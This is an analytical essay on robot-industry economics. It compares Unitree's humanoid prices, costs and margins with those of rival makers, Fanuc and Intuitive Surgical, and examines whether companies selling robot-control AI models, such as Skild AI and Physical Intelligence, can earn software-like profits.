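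Alphabet's data centres don't finance their own growth either. Revenue at Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies, doubled to $30.7 billion in the quarter, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That income is about a fifth of the group's capital spending. The comparison is unfair to the cloud business, because much of the new equipment also serves Google's search engine and its Gemini models. Still, the need for outside cash doesn't by itself separate robots from language models.

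A data centre owner has more ways than a robot owner to earn its money back if its plans go wrong. It can use the same chips to train a model one week and answer users' questions the next, or rent them to another company, even a competitor. A robot owner can also look for a new customer, but has to move the machine and prepare it for a different job. If a robot in the rental example stood idle for two months and then cost $5,000 to move and set up, its payback would take about seven months longer.

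Customers who rent computing power have also become willing to share the supplier's risk. A sponsored feature about Baidu on the Caixin website, *AI业务收入占比又过半，百度押注智能组织的深层逻辑* (2026), reports that more of the companies renting its AI chips are paying in advance and signing longer contracts. Its three largest chip-rental customers all renewed for several years, one for six times as long as before. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, says the payback period for this equipment is getting shorter. A robot supplier with contracts like these could borrow more cheaply, but few customers will commit to years of rent for a humanoid that has worked for only a few months.

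An owner who loses one customer can reassign the chips, but this helps much less if demand for AI falls everywhere, because every owner would then be looking for customers at once and rents would drop. Alphabet could absorb such a loss with its advertising profits, but Anthropic would have to renegotiate its computing contracts or raise more money.

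## What robot makers earn

In 2025 Unitree's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the robots it sold, was about 60 percent. It spent so little on research, selling and administration that its operating margin was about 41 percent, excluding one large charge for staff shares. Anthropic has a gross margin of about 85 percent on inference, but its operating margin was 8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. A company can therefore build every machine it sells and still have a higher operating margin than a language-model company. This is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the claim that robots don't scale like software, but Unitree's margins have fallen in 2026 and most of its rivals lose money.

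### Prices, costs and margins of Unitree's humanoids

The table divides the sales and costs in Unitree's prospectus by the number of humanoids it sold.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price | 593,400 yuan | 260,400 yuan | 166,400 yuan |
| Cost of sales per robot | 73,200 yuan | 80,100 yuan | 61,300 yuan |
| Gross profit per robot | 520,200 yuan | 180,400 yuan | 105,100 yuan |
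| Gross margin | 87.7 percent | 69.3 percent | 63.2 percent |
| Total gross profit | 2.6 million yuan | 74.3 million yuan | 548.3 million yuan |

Unitree says its 2023 figures aren't comparable with later ones, because it sold only five early robots that year, when humanoids were scarce. From 2024 to 2025, cost per robot fell by 23 percent, which alone would have raised the gross margin to 76 percent. But the average price fell by 36 percent, which alone would have cut the margin to 52 percent.

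Unitree says the price is lower because it cut prices in 2025 to defend its position as more companies entered the market, and because it sold a larger share of cheaper models. Its first humanoid, the H1, is about 180 centimetres tall. The G1, which it launched in May 2024, is about 132 centimetres tall and has a lower price, cost and gross margin than the H1.

The shift in sales from the H1 to the G1 could account for almost all of the fall in average price. Suppose an H1 costs 120,000 yuan to make and sells for 450,000, while a G1 costs 58,000 and sells for 150,000. If the H1's share of sales drops from 35 to 5 percent, the average price falls from 255,000 yuan to 165,000, the average cost from about 80,000 to 61,000, and the gross margin from 69 to 63 percent. These figures are very close to Unitree's real averages, even though each model's price and cost stay the same in the example.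 Since Unitree says it did cut prices, the shift's actual effect must be smaller.

Unitree earned 7.4 times as much gross profit from humanoids in 2025 as in 2024, but had to sell 12.7 times as many of them. Growth across the whole company was very profitable, but each extra yuan of revenue in 2025 came with 0.39 yuan of extra cost of sales. At Anthropic, serving costs rose by only 9 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

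### Why similar gross margins lead to profits and losses

The prospectus compares Unitree with four other Chinese robot makers. Adjusted net profit excludes items that accountants treat as exceptional, such as most government subsidies, investment gains and Unitree's large share charge. The table also excludes that charge from Unitree's administration costs.

| Company, 2025 | Gross margin | Research, share of revenue | Selling and administration, share of revenue | Adjusted net margin |
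|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 60.4 percent | 8.5 percent | 11.3 percent | 34.8 percent |
| DeepRobotics | 52.8 percent | 25.0 percent | 22.0 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Dobot | 46.5 percent | 23.2 percent | 49.0 percent | −25.0 percent |
| Leju | 40.8 percent | 25.2 percent | 44.9 percent | −30.1 percent |
| UBTech | 37.7 percent | 25.4 percent | 40.3 percent | −35.7 percent |

These companies' gross margins are a loose guide to the margins on humanoids, because the companies sell different products. DeepRobotics makes four-legged robots, and Dobot makes mostly robot arms that work beside people. UBTech also sells educational robots and household machines, and full-size humanoids became a large part of its business only in 2025.

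Unitree differs from its four rivals more in overheads than in gross margin. On average, the rivals spent 64 percent of revenue on research, selling and administration. If Unitree had spent that share, it would have made an operating loss of about 3 percent of revenue, even with its 60 percent gross margin. Unitree had only 516 employees at the end of 2025, not counting the contract workers who do much of its assembly. Size is part of the explanation, since Unitree had three to seven times the revenue of DeepRobotics, Dobot or Leju. But UBTech had more revenue than Unitree and still made a large loss.

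Growth has affected robot makers' margins differently. From 2023 to 2025, DeepRobotics' gross margin rose from 33 to 53 percent as its revenue grew nearly sevenfold. Leju's revenue grew almost fivefold, but its gross margin fell from 50 to 41 percent as it moved from small educational humanoids to full-size ones.

### Unitree's results in 2026

Unitree made a profit in each of the first three quarters of 2026, but its profit margin was lower than in 2025. The table combines figures from the prospectus with the third-quarter figures Unitree published in October. The second-quarter figures are the nine-month totals minus the first and third quarters.

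| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Reported net profit | Adjusted net profit | Adjusted net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 423 million yuan | 50 million yuan | 40 million yuan | 10 percent |
| Second | 729 million yuan | 224 million yuan | 204 million yuan | 28 percent |
| Third | 665 million yuan | 113 million yuan | 105 million yuan | 16 percent |

Over the same three quarters, Unitree's gross margin fell from 58.4 to 50.6 percent. Its cost of sales therefore rose from 41.6 to 49.4 percent of revenue. If the cost of each product had stayed the same, a 16 percent fall in prices would have produced that change. A shift towards less profitable products could have had the same effect.

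Higher research spending reduced Unitree's third-quarter profit more than the lower gross margin did. Research spending rose by 250 percent from a year earlier to 127 million yuan, or 19 percent of revenue, according to 胡 (2026), in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*. That is an increase of about 91 million yuan, whereas keeping the gross margin at its first-quarter level would have added about 52 million yuan to gross profit. The company attributes the research spending mainly to AI models, computing power, new products and a larger research team.

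Research is a fixed cost, so Unitree could in principle spread it over more robots later. In the first nine months of 2026, though, gross profit rose by about 284 million yuan from a year earlier, less than the increase of about 327 million yuan in research and selling expenses combined. Operations produced 194 million yuan of cash, 55 percent less than a year earlier.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says in Yicai Global's *Profitability Isn’t Absolute Criterion for Judging Robotic Firms, Unitree Founder Says* (2026) that the company will increase investment in promising technology such as AI even if profitability declines. Its share sale raised the money to do this. Unitree has set aside 2 billion yuan for AI models, about 14 times its entire research spending in 2025. Spread over four years, that would be about 500 million yuan a year, compared with adjusted profit of 591 million yuan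 in 2025.

### The charge that distorts profit growth

In Unitree's nine-month results, reported net profit rose 270 percent but recurring net profit fell 19 percent, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026). Reports that cite only one of these figures can seem to contradict each other.

| First nine months | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported net profit | 104 million yuan | 387 million yuan | +271 percent |
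| Adjusted net profit | 430 million yuan | 349 million yuan | −19 percent |

The difference comes from a charge of 349 million yuan in 2025, when Unitree's staff shareholding company bought new shares in Unitree. Accounting rules treat the benefit of such shares as an expense even though no cash leaves the company. Unitree recorded the whole charge as an administrative expense. The charge made 2025 profit look very low, so profit appeared to grow rapidly in 2026 even though the underlying business earned less than in 2025.

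Some reports mix reported and adjusted profit. Unitree went from a reported loss of 32 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to a reported profit of 274 million yuan in the first half of 2026, while its adjusted profit fell by 19 percent. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026) gives the 274 million yuan figure but describes it as 19 percent lower than a year earlier.

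Adjusted profit shows the trend better, but it slightly overstates the company's performance. It leaves out charges for shares given to staff, which dilute other owners' stakes even when they cost no cash, and Unitree expects more of these charges. Wang plans to pass all of his remaining stake in the staff scheme to employees, although most of that will happen years from now. Adjusted profit also includes the benefit of tax breaks, worth 104 million yuan in 2025.

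### Results at other robot makers

UBTech's gross margin is rising while Unitree's is falling. Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026) puts UBTech's margin at 44.7 percent for the first half of 2026, up 9.7 percentage points in a year. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids for 590 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan ($91,500) each. That price is nearly four times Unitree's average in 2025, partly because UBTech's robots are larger and it often sells them as part of custom systems for industrial customers.

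Even so, UBTech lost 339 million yuan in the half-year. It made a gross profit of 567 million yuan but spent 303 million on research and roughly 600 million on selling, administration and other costs. The loss narrowed from about 440 million yuan in the first half of 2025, according to UBTech's interim results for that year. Gasgoo also reports that it narrowed, by 23 percent, while Yicai Global mistakenly reports that it widened by 23 percent.

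Dobot's loss widened by 164 percent to 108 million yuan, even though its revenue more than doubled. Its research spending rose by 148 percent to about 100 million yuan, almost a third of its revenue. Rokae, which makes industrial arms as well as newer kinds of robot, reduced its loss by 13 percent to 79 million yuan.

AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker by shipments, had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half, according to Global Times. That is almost twice its revenue for all of 2025 and well above Unitree's 1.15 billion for the same six months. Unitree is therefore no longer the biggest seller, a position that helped it spread its overheads in 2025.

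### What Unitree's margins depend on

Most of Unitree's customers don't buy robots to replace workers. Universities bought most of its humanoids in 2025, and in 2026 its robots are still used mainly for research and commercial performances. A university compares the price of a G1 with that of other laboratory equipment, and an event company compares it with the ticket sales or publicity a dancing robot will bring in. Wages don't limit what these customers will pay the way they do for a factory.

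A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a Chinese factory worker costs 100,000 yuan a year and a robot does half as much work on one shift. The robot saves the factory 50,000 yuan a year. If yearly maintenance costs 15 percent of the purchase price and the factory wants its money back within four years, it can pay at most 125,000 yuan:

125,000/4 + 0.15 × 125,000 = 50,000

At Unitree's average cost in 2025, that price would give a gross margin of 51 percent. If the robot did only a quarter of a person's work, the factory could pay at most 62,500 yuan and the margin would be 2 percent. Two shifts would double both prices. The example favors Unitree because it assumes a robot with the parts of a G1 could do any useful factory work.

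Unitree also charges more for robots that customers can program, much as software companies charge more for a professional edition. The cheapest G1, R1 and H2 models can walk, dance and respond to standard commands, but only the more expensive education versions let customers write their own programs. The G1's starting price is below 100,000 yuan, while Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 166,400 yuan in 2025, so many customers must have bought education versions or larger robots. Some of the higher price pays for extra hardware, such as hands and more powerful computers, so it isn't all profit.

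Unitree has a broad customer base. Its five largest customers accounted for only 12 percent of revenue in 2025, and 44 percent of its sales of robots and components were outside China. Losing any one customer would do little harm, but a fall in research budgets or public interest could affect many at once. Unitree attributes much of its 2025 growth to the sudden popularity of humanoids, including the interest that followed its robots' dance on China's Spring Festival television gala.

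Making parts in-house is a more durable advantage. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reports that Unitree develops and makes more than 90 percent of its core components, including motors, gearboxes and laser sensors. Suppose a supplier sells a joint for 1,000 yuan at a 40 percent gross margin. A robot maker that could make the same joint at the supplier's cost of 600 yuan would save 10,000 yuan on a robot with 25 joints. At Unitree's average price, this would add 6 percentage points to the robot maker's gross margin.

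However, part of that gain comes only from recording the cost in a different place. A supplier pays its engineers out of its gross profit. A robot maker that designs its own joints pays its engineers out of its research budget, which is not deducted when calculating gross margin. Unitree's gross margin would therefore be higher than that of a company that buys its joints, even if the two had the same total costs.

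Unitree's research costs were also unusually low in 2025. It spent 145 million yuan on research, or about 5,100 yuan for each robot it sold, including the four-legged ones. Only 15 million yuan of the total went on rented computing and cloud services. The company concentrated on mechanical design and movement, and says it had not yet put its general-purpose AI models into its products on a large scale. Universities that want to develop their own models can use the robots without Unitree's, but factories need robots that can already do a job, so Unitree has to spend much more on AI before it can sell to them in large numbers.

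### Price competition and Unitree's own warnings

Other companies are competing for these margins. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times, and several now sell robots for a small fraction of Unitree's average price in 2025. China Daily lists starting prices of 29,900 yuan for Booster Robotics' K1 and 89,900 yuan for Astribot's industrial T1. Unitree now also sells a version of its R1 starting at 26,900 yuan ($3,968), less than half of what its average humanoid cost to make in 2025.

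The average price of Unitree's humanoids has probably fallen steeply. At its reported pace, the company built about 9,500 of them in the first half of 2026. If it sold 9,000, the average price can't have been above 128,000 yuan, even if all of its revenue came from humanoids. If humanoids made up about half of revenue, as in 2025, the average was about 66,000 yuan. To keep its gross margin above 50 percent at such prices, Unitree must also have cut its average cost substantially, most likely by selling more small robots.

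A higher price doesn't protect a company from this competition. The average price of Leju's full-size Kuavo robots fell by nearly 26 percent in 2025, to 308,100 yuan. If Leju's company-wide gross margin applied to these robots, each would have cost about 182,000 yuan to make, three times as much as Unitree's average humanoid.

Unitree warns in its prospectus that its gross margin may fall from its recent level. It expects direct competition from Tesla, and from Chinese carmakers and electronics companies that know more about mass production. It also depends on foreign parts, which make up about a fifth of its material purchases, and memory chips have become much more expensive worldwide. Rising chip prices would hurt Unitree more now than in 2025 because the gap between its prices and costs is smaller.

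In the first quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 68 percent from a year earlier, but adjusted profit fell by 53 percent, from 85 million to 40 million yuan. Research spending rose by 38 million yuan, and the company spent heavily on publicity around another appearance at the Spring Festival gala. The second quarter was much better, so some of this spending was probably seasonal. Still, selling expenses for the first nine months tripled from a year earlier to 230 million yuan, which suggests that the company faces significant competition.

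Investors seem to expect much higher profits later. Unitree sold its shares for 150.80 yuan each in August, and they traded at 666 yuan on 29 October, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). At that price the company was worth about 270 billion yuan, or more than 450 times its adjusted profit for 2025. Unitree would need to earn about 9 billion yuan a year, more than five times its 2025 revenue, to bring that ratio down to 30 without a fall in the share price.

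### Fanuc and Intuitive Surgical

Two older companies give some idea of what robot makers earn in mature markets. Fanuc, a Japanese company, has made industrial robots since the 1970s. Intuitive Surgical, based in California, makes the da Vinci system, which has robotic arms that a surgeon controls from a console. The figures below come from the companies' accounts, and Unitree's operating margin again excludes the share charge.

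| Company | Year | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 2025 | 60 percent | 41 percent |
| Fanuc | Year to March 2025 | 35–40 percent | 20 percent |
| Intuitive Surgical | 2024 | 67 percent | 28 percent |

Fanuc built its millionth robot in 2023 and makes its own motors and control systems, but this volume and in-house production have not given it a software-like gross margin. Much of the benefit of lower costs has gone to customers because Fanuc competes with other established makers and, increasingly, Chinese ones. Fanuc's margin is an imperfect measure of what its robots earn, because robots account for only about two-fifths of its sales. The rest comes mainly from machine-tool controllers, small machining centres and servicing.

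Fanuc is still a very profitable manufacturer, with an operating margin of 20 percent. That margin was 41 percent in the year to March 2015, when phone makers were buying large numbers of its machining centres to cut metal cases, and it halved over the following decade as that demand faded and competition grew. Unitree's operating margin was also 41 percent in 2025. If its gross margin fell to 37 percent at its 2025 costs, its average humanoid would sell for about 97,000 yuan, and its gross profit per robot would fall from 105,000 yuan to 36,000.

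Intuitive Surgical has a higher gross margin than Unitree and has kept it for many years. In 2024, systems brought in $1.97 billion of the company's $8.35 billion revenue, instruments and accessories $5.08 billion, and servicing $1.31 billion. The instruments that cut, grip and stitch have a fixed number of uses, often between 10 and 18. The system counts the uses and will not run with an instrument that has reached its limit, so the hospital has to buy another. On average, each machine in use brought in more than $600,000 a year from instruments and servicing.

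These sales resemble software subscriptions because the customer keeps paying after the first purchase, and switching to a rival would mean retraining surgeons and replacing expensive equipment. But Intuitive has to manufacture and deliver every instrument. Its cost of sales was $2.7 billion in 2024. Its gross margin is high because hospitals pay far more for an instrument than it costs to make. The price reflects years of limited competition, safety approvals and the value of an operation.

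Unitree has little recurring income. Complete robots made up 92 percent of its revenue in 2025, components another 6 percent, and rentals and technical services about 1 percent. To earn almost all of its revenue, it has to find new buyers each year or persuade old ones to buy another robot. Humanoid makers could sell replacement hands and batteries, and Agility already plans to charge a yearly fee for software and maintenance. But warehouse operators who compare a robot's hourly cost with a wage will resist large markups on spare parts, while a hospital can spread the price of a surgical instrument over operations that each cost thousands of dollars.

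### Whether parts suppliers earn more

If robot makers compete away their profits, more of the industry's profit might go to their suppliers. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2*, finds signs of this among makers of dexterous hands, while much of the robot assembly industry remains unprofitable. A hand maker can sell to dozens of rival robot companies without guessing which will succeed, and it needs less money for AI research. However, a price war has halved the price of some hands, so only makers that cut their costs faster than prices fall will benefit.

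Unitree sells parts as well as robots, and in 2025 the two were about equally profitable before research and overhead costs. Its gross margin was 59 percent on components such as robot arms, laser sensors and hands, 63 percent on humanoids and 57 percent on four-legged robots.

Suppliers with few competitors earn higher margins. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's gross margin on its Jetson robot computers is in the mid-60s percent, higher than that of any robot maker in Unitree's comparison. A robot maker can't easily replace an Nvidia computer because its engineers have written their software to run on it. Gearboxes are easier to replace. Leader Harmonious Drive, China's best-known maker of strain-wave gears, earned a net profit of 189 million yuan on revenue of 443 million in 2021, a margin of 43 percent. In 2024 it earned 56 million yuan on revenue of 387 million, a margin of less than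 15 percent, after more Chinese companies learned to make the same gears.

Most of Unitree's suppliers have little power over prices because the company keeps several sources for each type of material and shifts orders towards the cheaper ones. Its five largest suppliers provided only 23 percent of its materials in 2025. A supplier of ordinary machined parts therefore faces the same price pressure as the robot makers it sells to, but has no well-known brand to support its prices.

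## Selling the robot's software without building the robot

A company can sell the model that controls a robot and leave the parts, factories and repairs to others. This is the main objection to the claim that robots don't scale like software, because the company can supply each new robot with a copy of a model it already owns. The objection is partly right, since such a company can earn a high gross margin, but only on robots that someone else has paid to build.

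### How the business works

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco startup, opened its latest models to outside developers in October 2026. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the process:

1. The company trains one general model to handle many tasks and kinds of robot.
2. A customer records its own robot being guided through a task and uploads the recordings.
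3. The company's computers fine-tune the model, which means training it further until it suits that robot and task.
4. The customer tests the result and uses the failures to decide what to record next.
5. The finished model runs on the company's servers and sends instructions to the robot over the internet.

Almond, one of the early users, repeated this loop for four days to teach a two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. Some other users had trouble with their network connections.

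The seller can charge a yearly fee for each robot, or charge by the hour or task. For a robot that runs 3,400 hours a year and completes 60 tasks an hour, a fee of $2,000 a year equals 59 cents an hour or about one cent per task. If the seller charges by the hour or task, it loses income when the robot stands idle, whereas a customer on a yearly fee pays the same amount however much the robot works.

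| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Training the general model | Nothing, until the company trains a new one |
| Recordings and fine-tuning | New tasks and new kinds of robot |
| Remote computing | Hours that robots run |
| Installation and support | New sites and customers |

The cost of remote computing can be most of the fee or a small part of it. At the 18 cents per robot per hour estimated earlier for a large video-generating model, computing costs about $1,580 per robot per year if the chip does no other work while robots are idle. A $2,000 fee then leaves a gross margin of 21 percent. If the seller could use the chip for other work whenever a robot was idle, the cost would fall to about $610 and the margin would rise to 69 percent. With a model that let ten times as many robots share each chip, the margin would be 92 percent, higher than Anthropic's, even if the chip did no other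 work.

Support costs take up a larger share of the fees from customers with smaller fleets. Suppose an engineer who costs $200,000 a year spends four weeks setting up each customer. The setup costs about $15,000, which is three-quarters of the first year's fees from a customer with ten robots but less than 1 percent of the fees from a customer with 1,000.

Adapting a model to a new robot is getting easier but still takes work. Google DeepMind has a model that runs on the robot itself and needs only a few hours of data to adapt to a new body, according to The Robot Report. With this additional training, its success rate rose from 7 to 53 percent on one robot that was new to it and from 24 to 76 percent on another, according to Google documentation cited by gmagazine. Few factories could use a robot that failed a quarter of the time, so a customer would need more data, more engineering or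 an easier task.

### What the companies sell and earn

Skild AI, based in Pittsburgh, has the most revenue of the robot-model companies that have disclosed any. Its revenue was about $30 million in 2025 and had reached an annual rate of $100 million by September 2026, according to *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* (Popa, 2026). Its software runs on hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies. *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) lists ABB Robotics, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots among the robot makers Skild works with.

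If Skild's software runs on fewer than 1,000 robots, these figures imply that the company earns more than $100,000 a year from each. A robot that matched a $26-an-hour worker for 3,400 hours would save its owner only $88,400. Customers are therefore probably paying for things besides a software licence, such as hardware, installation or development work on robots that aren't yet in service. Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* attributes 10 percent of revenue to "mobility" and 4 percent to a product called Fetch, but doesn't break down the rest or give a gross margin.

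The projects Skild names are at different stages. The company is deploying robots with Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn to assemble Nvidia's computers, running a pilot in commercial kitchens with the trading company Mitsui, and working towards deployment at Sumitomo Wiring Systems. Skild tested its newest model, S1, at Nvidia's factory in Houston and plans a wider rollout by 2027, according to *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026).

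Physical Intelligence has no revenue yet, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company wants to raise at least $1 billion. It does have users, and one of them, Actor, runs a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab.

Only funding figures are known for two younger companies. Generalist AI raised $400 million, as Dotson (2026) reports in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*. The Chinese startup 息壤开物 (Xirang Kaiwu) has chosen not to build robots. Investors valued it at $500 million when it was just over two months old, according to DoNews' *5亿美元估值背后* (2026).

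| Company | Valuation | Known revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | $11.5 billion, in talks at about $20 billion | None yet |
| Skild AI | More than $14 billion | $100 million a year, at the pace of September 2026 |
| Generalist AI | $2 billion | Not known |
| 息壤开物 | $500 million | Not known |

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models can control several makers' robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a version in July that can control the whole body of a humanoid, such as Apptronik's Apollo 2. An improved version followed in November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as Google's most capable model of this kind. In July, Google offered only selected partners the models that produce movements. Any developer can use Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans tasks and leaves the movements to other software. *Introducing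 Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) shows it directing Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

ER 2 costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to Maxim AI, which compares model prices. If a robot sent it one 250-token image every second and got 20 tokens back each time, the customer would pay about $2.50 an hour, or $8,600 for a year of 3,400 hours. If the robot requested a new plan only every ten seconds, the yearly bill would be $860. Alphabet doesn't report how much it earns from these models.

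Nvidia gives away its GR00T robot models and makes its money on the computers that train and run such models. SemiAnalysis puts Nvidia's gross margin on data-centre chips in the mid-to-high 70s percent, above the margin on its robot computers. Nvidia can therefore profit from robot models before the companies that sell them do. Skild trained its S1 model on Nvidia's equipment (Daws, *Skild trains S1 robot physical AI model on NVIDIA infrastructure*, 2026), and Nvidia took part in Skild's January funding round (Bloomberg, *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round*, 2026). A deployment at an investor's factory is weaker evidence of demand than one at a company with no stake in the seller.

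### Three kinds of robot company

In 2024 the head of AI at the humanoid maker 1X described three ways to get robots into wide use. A software-only company can earn high margins if nobody else can match its model, but robot makers and their customers may refuse to share data with it. A narrow company builds the hardware and software for one job, such as mowing lawns. Most robot companies that provide value today work this way, but they rarely expand beyond their niche. A general company builds a body and software meant for any job. Its market is almost unlimited, but nobody had succeeded with this approach. 1X had chosen it, so its head of AI had a stake in the comparison.

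Companies that build robots for narrow tasks still have the longest record of selling useful robots. In an analysis with data to 2024, the investment publication Colossus finds that only factory arms and robot vacuum cleaners have reached a broad market. It also counts about 80,000 new warehouse robots a year, which add about $2 billion in yearly revenue, or $25,000 each. Waymo, whose robots only drive, has also found many paying customers. But iRobot's bankruptcy shows that success in a niche doesn't protect a company from cheaper rivals.

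Companies that make general-purpose robots have built thousands of humanoids since 2024, but few of them replace a paid worker. Even Unitree's profit comes mainly from sales to laboratories. Investors are still funding new entrants such as Humanoid, as SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026) reports. Software-only companies had almost no sales in 2024, so Skild's growth is the biggest change since then, even if part of its revenue comes from services.

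### The installed-base limit

A model company that charges a yearly fee for each robot, like a royalty, has revenue of

royalty revenue = robots in use × annual fee

The table assumes that one company supplies every robot, so it shows the most that any seller could earn.

| Annual fee | 40,000 robots | 1 million robots | 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $20 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
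| $2,000 | $80 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| $10,000 | $400 million | $10 billion | $100 billion |

The first column is close to the number of humanoids that makers had built by mid-2026. A company that collected a $2,000 fee on every one of them would bring in less than Skild's current revenue. Physical Intelligence would need about $1.3 billion in annual revenue, or the fees from 667,000 robots, to support a $20 billion valuation at 15 times revenue, the multiple used earlier for Figure.

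Model companies can sell software for existing robots instead of waiting for humanoids. Factories had more than 3.4 million industrial robots in use by February 2024, according to Contrary Research, and 667,000 is about a fifth of that. But many of those arms repeat one programmed movement and would gain little from a general model. Some companies add software to other machines that customers already own. Bedrock Robotics fits self-driving equipment to contractors' excavators. Emergence, an investor in the company, says this brings it "much closer to software economics". Bedrock doesn't have to pay for the excavators, but someone still has to install sensors and a computer on each one.

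If a software company's market share and fee per robot stay the same, its revenue doubles when the number of robots doubles. It can grow faster by winning a larger share, but once it supplies every robot, it has to raise the fee to do so. The number of robots doesn't limit a language-model company, since most of its customers already own a phone or a computer.

But royalties can grow faster than robot production. Suppose makers build a million robots a year, sell them for $20,000 each, and each robot lasts five years. Their sales revenue stays at $20 billion a year. A software company that charges $2,000 a year for each robot in use collects $2 billion a year from the first million robots and $10 billion a year once five million are in use. Its revenue then stops growing, because new robots only replace old ones.

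Better software can also justify a much higher fee. The example robot in the section on hourly costs does work worth $44,200 a year and costs its owner about $30,400, which leaves less than $14,000 to split between a higher software fee and the customer's saving. A new model that doubled the robot's output would add another $44,200 of work a year with no change to the body. This is the best argument that software companies could capture much of the industry's profit, but they could keep that money only if customers had no comparable model to switch to.

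### Fleet data and reliability

A company with its own fleet can collect a lot of data cheaply. If 1,000 robots each complete two movements a minute, they record as many movements in 38 minutes as the DROID dataset's collectors did in a year. But most of the fleet's recordings would be nearly identical. Skild AI argues that a robot gains little from thousands more examples of a movement it already performs well, but that combining data from many specialised robots improves a general model.

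The need for varied data favours a model company with many customers over a robot maker whose fleet does a single job, provided that the customers share their data. Concerns about data can also lead governments to intervene. In November 2026 ABB confirmed that Chinese regulators had blocked the $5.4 billion sale of its robotics division to the Japanese group SoftBank (Wessling, 2026, *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics*). The regulators were concerned that data from the robots would go abroad and be used to train AI models. SoftBank had led Skild's January funding round, so the deal would have given it a large robot maker as well as a stake in a model company.

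Integration also makes faults easier to fix. When a robot drops a part, the cause could be the model, the network or a worn gripper. If three different companies supply these, each can blame the others while the customer's production line stays idle. Figure solved its forearm problem by redesigning the wrist, which a company that sold only the model could not have done.

Skild's experience weakens the case for selling software alone. The company took a week to get a robot to cook its first egg, and another two months to make it work reliably with different eggs and in different kitchens. It says the last 5 percent of performance takes far more effort than the first 95, and that a robot with 99.9 percent accuracy is useless on a factory line if it is ten times too slow. S1 should reduce this work, because an operator can show it a new task in a single video. By Skild's figures, S1 succeeds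 96 percent of the time on tasks it has seen but only 66 percent on new ones.

The main argument for selling software separately is that it takes less capital. SemiAnalysis expects most of the money in robotics to go into robots and factories, and a model company can leave that spending to others. The $1 billion that Physical Intelligence wants to raise would build only 50,000 robots at $20,000 each. A model company can also switch to arms on wheels if they sell better than humanoids, while a humanoid maker would be left with a factory built for the wrong robot.

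### Personal computers and smartphones

Personal computers are the most encouraging precedent for selling software separately from hardware. Microsoft collected a fee on most PCs while PC makers such as Compaq competed on price. Emergence uses both companies as evidence that the profit goes to "assemblers", which turn components into finished products, but Microsoft sold an operating system and let other companies build the computers. Microsoft's history also fits the installed-base limit. Once most PCs ran its software, it earned more per machine by selling other programs, such as Office. A robot-model company could likewise charge extra for new skills.

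Smartphones are a less encouraging precedent. Google lets phone makers use Android for free and earns money from advertising and app sales. Apple makes both the phone and its software, and takes most of the industry's profit on a much smaller share of sales. A warehouse robot has no audience for advertisements, so a model company that gave its software away would need something else to sell, as Nvidia does.

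Robots also differ from computers and phones in ways that make their software harder to sell separately. A Windows program ran almost identically on a Compaq and a rival's PC, but robot arms differ in reach, strength and friction, so the software needs separate recordings and tests for each. Robot buyers are also less likely to be able to set up their own machines than PC owners were. When a robot fails, it can injure someone rather than just lose a document, as a PC might, and the software company and the robot's maker may dispute who is liable.

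Microsoft's customers also found it hard to leave Windows because thousands of other companies wrote programs for it. Nothing comparable yet keeps customers with one robot model. A customer that has recorded 500 demonstrations of a task can often use the same recordings to fine-tune a competitor's model.

Software companies may also have less power over robot makers than they had over PC makers. Colossus estimates that ABB, Fanuc, KUKA and Yaskawa together sell about 75 percent of industrial arms. Companies that large can bargain over the fee, or develop their own models, more easily than a small PC maker could.

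### How free models could lower the fee

Physical Intelligence has released two of its earlier models, π0 and π0.5, for anyone to download, and Nvidia's GR00T models are also free. A customer won't pay much more for a closed model than the value of the extra work it does compared with a free one. If a closed model lets a robot do 60 percent of a person's work and a free model 50 percent, then at $26 an hour and 3,400 hours a year, the closed model is worth up to $8,840 more per year. If the free model reaches 58 percent, that falls to $1,768.

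Language-model companies have kept high margins despite competition from free models, partly because their customers keep moving to newer models. Robot-model companies could also keep high margins as long as each new model lets robots do more. But a better model won't help a robot that already packs boxes as fast as the conveyor delivers them, so its owner has little reason to pay for one instead of using a free model.

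Someone still has to adapt and run a free model. Two engineers at $200,000 each cost $40,000 per robot in a fleet of ten and $400 per robot in a fleet of 1,000, not counting computing costs. A small customer would much rather pay a $2,000 fee. The owners of the largest fleets, who would pay the most in royalties, have the strongest reason to switch to a free model or demand a lower price.
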